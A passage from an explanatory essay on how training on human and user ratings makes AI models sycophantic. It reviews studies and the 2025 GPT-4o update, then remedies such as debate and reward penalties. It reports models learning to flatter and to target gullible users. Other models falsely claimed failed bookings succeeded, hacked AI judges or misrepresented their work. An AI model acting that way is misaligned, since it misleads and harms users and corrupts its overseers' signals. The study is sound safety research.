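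Two further studies gave AI advisers an answer to argue for, right or wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the advisers persuaded participants 82% of the time with false answers and 76% with true ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled quiz takers more often than human persuaders with a financial incentive did, but most quiz takers still avoided the wrong answers. The results may differ partly because the 2026 study selected questions according to each participant's confidence. Both studies show that people can be poor judges of a persuasive model, but neither tests whether preference training makes this worse.

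When training rewards a wrong answer, the answer's style seems to carry over to new questions more than its content does. Yue and Vance found that models mostly memorised, question by question, the false answers their AI judges had rewarded, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the models gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. Invented quotations and an assured tone are also matters of style, so they could carry over in the same way.

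### Which case do hard tasks resemble?

A model that reviews a large codebase or a long contract has usually processed the whole text, but the rater has only minutes and may check a few points. This most resembles the shopping chatbot, where the model had the facts and the rater did not. The gap is usually smaller than it was there, because a rater can check some things and the model sometimes draws the wrong conclusion from what it has read. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment better matches questions that neither the model nor the rater can settle at the time, such as long-range forecasts. Programming with a thorough set of tests is more like the repaired version.

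Raters also tend to hear only one side. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person using an AI system typically has to accept or reject a single model's answer. The paper reviews experiments in which a judge could question a single model that argued for an answer, and the answer was wrong half the time. Judges were less accurate here than when two models argued for opposing answers. The human judges made many of their mistakes because the model had obscured the relevant evidence.

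Neither side of the dispute over the reading experiment tested this mixed case with people. To test it, researchers would have to give the model the full story, train it on the verdicts of raters who had three minutes to read, and then measure how often new evaluators accept its wrong answers. Accuracy could well rise, since even hurried readers catch some errors. The false positive rate could also rise, because the remaining wrong answers would be the ones that hurried readers had failed to catch.

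## What happens when the ratings come from users?

Unlike the evaluators in the reading experiment, users who press thumbs-up in a chat window aren't paid for reaching the right verdict, and they are often judging replies about their own health, work or family.

User feedback has advantages over annotator feedback. The user wrote the prompt and knows what it meant, which the InstructGPT raters sometimes had to guess. A user can also run the code or cook the recipe before rating the response. OpenAI considers thumbs ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the ratings are free for developers. Training on them also suits a company that wants satisfied customers.

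Users have no guidelines telling them to put accuracy before pleasantness, and they often rate a response immediately, before anyone has acted on its advice. When a response corrects a user's false belief, the user who rates it is the one it contradicts. A thumbs rating also applies to a single response, so users lack the side-by-side comparison with a candid reply that may help an annotator notice flattery.

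A model can also find out more about users than about annotators. Williams and colleagues note that a model in training usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only the mistakes that annotators make on average. A user's messages, however, reveal opinions, moods and worries, and a chatbot with a memory feature may have notes from earlier conversations. Training on user feedback can therefore reward a model for exploiting different weaknesses in different users.

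### Rating replies to one's own prompts

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why a rater might prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistake. The rater may not share the mistaken belief but find agreement kinder, or may hold the same belief and prefer the reply that matches it, which the paper calls self-agreement. Users who rate replies to their own prompts always share the mistake, while independent raters do only some of the time. The paper therefore conjectures that training on users' ratings of replies to their own prompts produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than training on independent ratings.

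In an invented example, one person in five believes that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and raters compare a reply that agrees with this belief to one that corrects it. Believers choose the agreeing reply 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If raters come from the whole population, they choose the agreeing reply in 40% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula scores the correction about 0.4 points higher. If the raters are the believers who asked the question, they choose the agreeing reply in 80% of comparisons, and it scores about 1.4 points higher. Each group's preferences are the same in both cases, but training on the believers' ratings would make the model more sycophantic instead of less.

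The paper's experiments can't settle the conjecture because they measured the tilt in existing reward models and didn't compare the two ways of collecting ratings. The comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives the conjecture some indirect support. Chatbot Arena voters, who write their own prompts, favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims much more strongly than the hh-rlhf raters did. Over all comparisons, however, the lean towards agreement was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, and the two datasets differ in many ways besides who wrote the prompts. For a cleaner test, researchers could have users and strangers rate the same pairs of replies, fit a reward model to each set of ratings, and compare the tilts.

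### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback apparently going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's brief statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

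The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can have this effect even if the primary signal is sound. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the honest one. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply leads by 0.4 points. If it counts for 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. Training favours flattery once the thumbs signal counts for more than a third of the total. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

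Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's deployment checks didn't include a test for sycophancy either, though researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

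OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a weak check on this fault because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learned to win users' approval will do well on those measures.

The behaviour arrived with the update, so the update very probably caused it, but the evidence that thumbs ratings were responsible is weaker. OpenAI did not report a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs reward. In what it calls an early assessment, it says only that each change may have played a part and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. In its earlier statement, OpenAI simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also said there that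 it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the problem may have been how much weight they were given. The quick rollback shows that a developer can undo a failure of this kind once enough people notice it.

### Training on simulated users

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's update, but Williams and colleagues studied a similar incentive in a controlled setting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds on the approval of simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated the replies. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the next round started with the updated model. The team used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it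 doesn't need pairs of responses.

The experiment had four settings, with 128,000 different opening prompts between them.

| Setting | What earns the simulated user's approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | No mention of an error in the booking tool, which the user can't see | Say that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
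| Action advice | The user tries something harmful, enjoys it and rates later replies more highly | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers because the original model almost always behaved well outside some of the action-advice conversations, and KTO finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. Repetition may explain part of the result. In the earlier worked example, one round of strong pressure raised a rare behaviour from 0.1% of responses to only 0.7%, but four such rounds, each starting from the previous round's model, would raise it to about 75%. The researchers saw similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion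 parameters.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that could be exploited in this way. That is implausible for therapy conversations, where many real people would give a hard truth a better rating, so the team created two kinds of user for this setting. "Gameable" users approved when the model encouraged them to do harmful things, and the others approved of good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

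98% of the ratings didn't outweigh the other 2% because a policy can give different responses to different prompts. If something in the prompt distinguishes the two groups of users, the policy can get approval from both. The larger group would have dominated if the model had to treat everyone alike.

Whether that cue is reliable enough depends on how many gameable users and how many others give it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are gameable, and 90% of the gameable users and 1% of the others mention relying on the chatbot for every decision. Then 180 gameable users and 98 others mention it, so encouraging everyone who mentions it wins more approval than cautioning them. If 5% of the others mentioned it, they would number 490, and cautioning them all would win more approval.

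Gameable users were probably easier to identify in the experiment than they would be in real life. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds and was instructed to imply that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged when the backgrounds didn't present gameable users as gullible, but the two groups still had to differ in some way that the model could detect. With real people, a model might not detect such a difference from a single short message, but it might from a year of stored conversations.

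### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

The team first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data was 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

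These tests missed much of the problem even without the extra safety data. Training on user feedback often barely changed the scores, and when 2% of users were gameable, any difference from the original model disappeared. A benchmark score is an average, so if a model misbehaves with one user in fifty, the score moves by at most 2 percentage points, and not at all if the test prompts don't resemble that user's.

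Filtering the training conversations worked better. GPT-4o-mini removed those it classified as harmful before the model trained on them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that checked conversations against written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. The filter tended to miss these attempts at dissuasion. Users might never have noticed them either, though they would eventually have discovered that a booking had failed. In therapy talk, filtering removed much of the bad conduct from the training data, yet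 the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

Asking the model to reason before it replied almost never stopped it from giving the harmful advice. The written reasoning usually justified the advice as good for the user, even when this required misreading what the user had said. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, though they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

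### How far to trust the simulation

The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, especially the action-advice setting, where trying something harmful always turns out to be enjoyable. They also chose settings in which they expected problems. The model trained mainly on the approval of simulated users, whereas OpenAI combined thumbs ratings with several other signals. So the experiment can't show how often commercial assistants behave like this.

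Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation doesn't need to resemble most people. If a few real users in a hundred reward bad advice, the 2% result suggests that a model could learn to identify them during training. That probably holds only where the cues are good enough to tell those users apart. The booking result depends less on unusual users, since no user can see a tool fail. The paper also cites Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence from real people, and argues that annotators should be harder to exploit than users. The experiment is weaker support now that the re-examination has shown how little of each story the models in the reading task received.

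### What affirmation does to people

Simulated users also can't show whether the replies people like leave them worse off. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models affirm what a user has done or plans to do, then tested the effects of such affirmation on 2,405 people.

The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On average they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% because the researchers chose only posts whose authors the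 community had judged to be in the wrong. The models also affirmed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

These rates leave out responses that neither affirmed nor rejected the action. For the general requests, the median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of 3,027 questions, so the endorsement rate of nearly nine in ten applies to those verdicts and not to everything users proposed. The Reddit verdicts reflect one community's norms, although the result held when the team used other people's judgements instead.

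In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In a third, 800 participants talked to an affirming or a critical model for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The imagined disputes produced larger effects. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

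Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the affirming model more, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Whether the style was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't significantly reduce its influence.

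Cheng and colleagues compared affirming replies only with critical ones, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference they found may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some of the affirmation may have been deserved. The study also included only Americans and measured only their intentions after one conversation.

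### Satisfaction as a training target

Even with these limits, the study shows a problem with training models to satisfy users. If people give more thumbs-up to replies they consider better, they will rate the affirming model higher in disputes like these, even though it leaves them less willing to make peace. A measure of how often people come back would favour it too.

Waiting longer before asking for a rating may not help much. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Delayed ratings worked for the shopping chatbot because customers had found out by then whether the product met their needs. Someone who follows advice not to apologise to a friend doesn't find out what an apology would have achieved, and may remain pleased with the advice for years.

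Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that training on users' approval would reward affirmation, but not how much of the affirmation in these 11 models came from such training. The researchers suggest that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement, but they didn't train models on different signals or compare versions from before and after preference training. Yang and colleagues' finding that open models were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning is a reason for caution about this explanation.

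### How sycophantic are current models?

Most of the models in the *Science* study are from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic found "concerning forms of sycophancy" when they tested each other's models in that period. The available measurements suggest improvement since then. Wizwand's results table, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, lists a sycophancy prevalence score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, compared with 5.2 for gpt-5-main and 4 for gpt-5-thinking, both from 2025.

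For more recent models, the evidence is mainly developers' comparisons with their own earlier models. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6 on sycophancy, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. The reservation matters because a model that discourages every plan would also do well on a test that counts only flattery.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports progress on related problems. In long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations, Astra followed OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Sol was also ten times as likely as Astra not to admit that a search tool was missing. These results are useful, but a model that reports honestly on its code can still tell a user that they were right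 to cut off a sister.

None of these comparisons gives a rate for a late-2026 model that can be compared with GPT-4o's. An average could also hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced. They recommend inspecting a model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which only the developer can do.

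## How far can the training signal be corrected?

Developers can try to correct the ratings, correct the scores that a reward model derives from them, or change who does the judging. Improving raters' working conditions is the simplest remedy, because it leaves the rest of RLHF unchanged.

### Helping raters judge better

Giving raters more time removes the mistakes they make from rushing, such as the hurried rater's mistake about the medical test. It helps less when the task itself is hard, such as checking model-written summaries, where raters missed many errors even with no time limit.

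Practice seems to make raters more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, using online research. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% in a later round, when the pool had more experience. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available data usually omit hours worked and breaks taken. Developers could also record these and check whether tired raters tend to err in the same direction.

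Delaying the rating removes a different error, the rater's overoptimistic guess about what will follow. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones is unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the decision of their shopping chatbot's customer, and its outcome, before the rating. Mistakes in the simulation are tolerable as long as the chatbot's reply can't influence the simulated facts, because raising false hopes then doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. In the study with real people, the average purchase was worth 0.43 after training on delayed ratings and −0.16 after training on immediate ones, where buying nothing is worth 0.

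A simulator has no table of features from which to determine how advice about a marriage turns out, so its errors would affect the ratings. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so their later ratings couldn't reflect a good purchase they had missed.

Developers can have another model point out flaws that raters overlook. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred these critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead raters to make new mistakes. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

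Raters' accuracy depends heavily on how much of the AI's opinion they see. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and tested nine ways of showing its work to raters, using the sentences it was least confident about. Search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the verdict was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Once the pool of raters had more practice, the evidence stopped helping, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate overall.

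*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem across 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Showing raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, barely changed the committees' overall accuracy. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In one dataset, the share of unsafe plans they recognised also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%.

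The comparison is observational, so differences between groups of raters may explain some of the drop. If the drop is real, it matters more for training than overall accuracy does, because a reward model learns the mistakes that raters share. Assisted raters tend to repeat the AI's mistakes, while unaided raters make many mistakes that differ from the AI's.

### Subtracting the bias from the reward

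If developers know which way an error leans, they can correct the score without changing the raters. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for responses that endorse a user's false belief:

r_corr(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y)

A is 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty λ should be just large enough that training doesn't make agreement more common than in the starting model. Subject to that condition, the corrected policy should stay as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the policy ordinary RLHF would produce.

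We can find λ by first splitting the responses to a prompt into those that agree and those that correct. The divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy then has two parts, one for the change in the two groups' shares and one for changes within each group. The second part is zero if the responses within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the smallest correction scales down all the agreeing responses by the same factor. Subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the agreeing responses' scores does this, because training weights a response with score r by e^(βr), and the penalty multiplies that weight by e^(−βλ).

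With p as the starting share of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ as the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses, the odds of agreement after training are

( p / (1 − p) ) · ( m₁ · e^(−βλ) / m₀ )

These equal the starting odds when m₁ · e^(−βλ) = m₀, which gives

λ = max( 0, (1/β) · log( m₁ / m₀ ) )

Taking the maximum with zero removes the penalty where training would reduce agreement anyway. In the earlier example, where every agreeing response scored 0.5 points too high, λ is 0.5 at any pressure, and agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 76% at β = 4. In the example with rare but very high-scoring corrections, λ is about 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 2 and zero at β = 3, so a penalty tuned for one level of pressure can be wrong at another.

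Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that holds the average rate of agreement steady, though agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Neither kind of penalty removes sycophancy that a model had before preference training. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, nearly all of the sycophancy was present before that training.

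Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but an earlier experiment used a similar one. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe on a reward model's internal activations to give each response a sycophancy score, then subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. The roughly 400 training examples included cases where the user was right, so that the probe wouldn't score all agreement as sycophantic.

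They tested the corrected reward on comments about 300 poems, using best-of-N selection with N up to 32. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. A sycophantic model praises the poems that users like and criticises the ones they dislike. This difference grew with N when the public reward model UltraRM picked the comments, and shrank when the corrected reward picked them. Another reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without correction, and subtracting the probe's score reduced it further.

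Selecting from 32 comments is an easy test, because the model can't learn to evade the probe. Suppose, in the example with the 0.5-point bias, that a detector always misses certain agreeing responses, initially one in five, perhaps because they agree by leaving out inconvenient facts. Even with the penalty, agreement would rise from 30% to 49% at β = 4, and the detector would miss about two-thirds of the agreeing responses. At β = 10, agreement would reach 93%, nearly all of it undetected.

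Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which arises because agreement is often implicit and hard to tell from neutrality. The penalty also applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone or something must first establish whether it is. Raters who share the user's misconception have already got that judgement wrong.

### AI judges and written principles

An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it can read a long document in full. The best-known method for training with AI feedback is constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a model drafts responses, criticises them against the principles and rewrites them. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better follows a given principle, and these choices help train the reward model. The method uses the kind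 of legible value judgements that Barnett saw in GPT-4.

The written principles become part of the objective, so a mistake in them is a misspecification too. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains how it reorganised its own principles in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's boundaries and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need to use judgement in cases that instructions don't cover.

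A judge working from broad written values, such as care, has a reason to mark down a flattering reply that a rater would have liked. But broad values need interpretation, and judges might disagree about whether a comforting reply or a candid one shows more care. Judges also need facts that no wording of the values can supply, such as whether the chance of disease after a positive test is 9% or 90%.

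AI judges also have their own biases. When Papadatos and Freedman had GPT-4 decide which of two comments on a poem was more positive, swapping the order of the comments changed its choice in 17.5% of comparisons. Asking it to reason first raised this to 27.5%. This was a small check on a model that is now old. Developers can cancel this particular bias by running each comparison in both orders, as Papadatos and Freedman did.

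Training can lead a model to exploit biases in the reward that nobody has thought to correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, provided the reward by judging whether each answer was correct. The judge's scores kept rising, while accuracy on new problems rose and then fell.

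Adding more AI judges helps little. In *SLMJury*, a 2026 study of small models as judges, the best panel of three reached 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors, and of 0.41 between human errors and those of either model. If the errors of every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.60, the average of three judges would be only as reliable as the average of about 1.4 independent judges, and adding more judges could not raise that number above 1.7.

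*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports an even closer match. Stronger models from several companies judged cases that one judging model had confidently got wrong. On 82 of the 83 cases that every model judged, the median verdict of three of the stronger models repeated the error. The cases were selected for that error, so the figure doesn't show how often AI judges are wrong in general. Some of the reference answers may also have been wrong, like those the physicists found when they audited their benchmarks.

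### Automatic checks

Where an automatic check exists, verifiable rewards remove the errors that come from opinion. For example, a warm tone doesn't affect whether a program passes a unit test. When Kenton and colleagues replaced an AI judge with a program that compared each final answer with the known one, peak accuracy on new problems was 77.3% instead of 72.6%.

Someone still has to write the check, and it can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, gives a model a real problem report from a software project and runs tests on its fix. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

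For example, suppose a report requires a clear error message when a file is missing, and the test checks for the exact words "File not found". A fix that prints "No such file" meets this requirement but always fails the test, while a model that has memorised the project's own fix passes. In training, such a test would penalise good programs and reward memory or lucky guesses about the wording.

SWE-bench Verified is used to evaluate models, but developers train on similar unit tests. Tests can also be too lenient, as when Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest ones. Both kinds of error are systematic, but they are easier to fix than a bias among raters because a developer can read the test, correct it and rerun it on every past answer. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement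 means what the mathematician intended.

Training a model with a correct check doesn't guarantee that what it learns will generalise to new problems. Kenton and colleagues found a larger gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones with the answer checker than with the AI judge. The more serious limit is that no program can check the answers to most of what people ask an assistant, such as whether to apologise to a friend.

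### Debate

A rater who hears only one side may miss a flaw that an opponent would point out. In debate, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The method relies on a lie being harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent. The judge then only has to recognise a flaw, which is easier than finding one.

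The latest evidence from human participants is encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants had a single adviser that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

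Debate looks better in that comparison partly because its group started lower and had more room to improve. The adviser also had to argue for whichever statement it was given. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that such a rule can make a single adviser look weaker than it is, because it may have to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen. And 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two options. Groups of people did better when Carro and colleagues combined their judgements by weighted voting, going from 45.8% to 65.3%.

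Reading the debates helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. This inconsistency is a problem for large-scale training, which needs far more verdicts than people can give and so has to rely partly on AI judges.

Style can still sway raters when they judge debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used a manipulative technique: extra length, jargon, fallacies, or early claims meant to anchor the reader's opinion. Taken together, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for individual techniques were too uncertain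 to distinguish from chance.

The researchers kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater's rhetoric might have less effect, though a debater trained to win might have more. No one in the study saw a debate in which both sides used the same technique. Training would probably produce such debates, and the effects might then cancel out.

Kenton and colleagues ran such training with one model that both solved problems and criticised the solutions, using the same weak judge as in the earlier run. Each role's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, so six votes for the solver gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between the run without a critic and the run with an answer checker. More usefully, accuracy stayed high as training continued. With a weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the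 judge's errors sooner, but an extra round of argument made up for this.

The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not it was right, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

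### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Developers might not need to correct every label if a capable model can perform well despite its supervisor's mistakes. A critic in the 2023 exchange about GPT-4 hoped for this, and later that year a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns tested the idea, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. When the team also trained it to favour its own confident answers over the labels, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5.

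The results were much weaker for reward modelling, in which the student had to predict which chat responses people preferred. The student typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the student could achieve with good labels. Burns and colleagues also warned that a strong model may copy human errors more easily than those of a weak model, because it has read a great deal of human writing and can predict how people go wrong.

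Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic provides more recent evidence, although they designed it to study something else. The judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself. The model it supervised started slightly below that level and rose to 72.6%, surpassing the judge, but then got worse as it learned which wrong answers the judge would accept. The run would have supported the optimists if it had ended early, and the pessimists if it had continued for long enough. Whether a strong model copies a flaw may therefore depend on how much developers train it, as well as on the flaw itself.

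Models copy some flaws more easily than others, as they did with the rewarded preference for length in Yue and Vance's experiment. OLMo 3 tends to back down when challenged, which suggests that a model can also learn a flaw that nobody would notice by reading the labels.

### Errors that nobody notices

Each of these remedies needs someone or something that can identify the error: a rater with the right evidence, a detector of false agreement, a test writer, or a judge who recognises a good objection. Weak-to-strong generalisation might correct an error that no one has identified, but developers would need correct answers to confirm the correction.

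Some errors become visible only after release. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The harm done in the meantime may be permanent, but developers can turn users' complaints into new tests and change the training signal. This works best for failures that many people see and recognise. A correction can also make the problem harder to detect. With the filter in place in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation, the model switched from falsely confirming bookings to dissuading users from making them.

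Other errors escape every evaluator the developer has. On about 22% of Shi and colleagues' items, both Sonnet and the committee of unaided people were wrong. Even a perfect method for choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy, and the methods the team tried did no better on average than the more accurate of the two alone. The team had picked datasets on which both people and models make mistakes, so the share of items that both get wrong would be lower for everyday requests. The team could measure that share only because the datasets came with reliable answers.

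Later evaluators may catch errors that today's evaluators miss. For example, GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed mistakes in the TheoPhysEval solutions. But more capable models also produce work that is harder to check, and it isn't clear which effect will be stronger.

While nobody can see such an error, the usual warning signs may not appear, because raters and users approve and the reward goes up. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The researchers could tell when training should have stopped only because they had an answer key.

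## Is this the paperclip problem in a new form or a milder flaw?

An error that raters, users and developers all miss could remain a nuisance or become much worse. Bostrom's paperclip machine is the usual example of the worse outcome, but it differs from a model trained on human ratings in several ways.

| | Paperclip machine | Model trained on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Where the objective comes from | Programmers choose a single goal | Raters' choices, a reward model that imitates them, and other signals that developers combine |
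| How far it misses | It leaves out nearly everything people value | It is roughly right on most everyday requests, wrong in some predictable ways, and possibly far off in unfamiliar situations |
| Whether anything literally maximises it | Yes, by assumption | Training pushes towards high scores, but people disagree about whether the trained model itself pursues them |
| Who could notice | Everyone, but too late | Users, auditors and developers, except where they share the raters' mistake |
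| Whether anyone can change it afterwards | No, because the machine resists | Developers can retrain or withdraw today's models, though a more capable one might resist |

So far the ratings problem is milder than the paperclip problem in every row of the table. Someone who considers it potentially catastrophic can accept this and still argue that the differences will shrink as models become more capable.

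### The severe view

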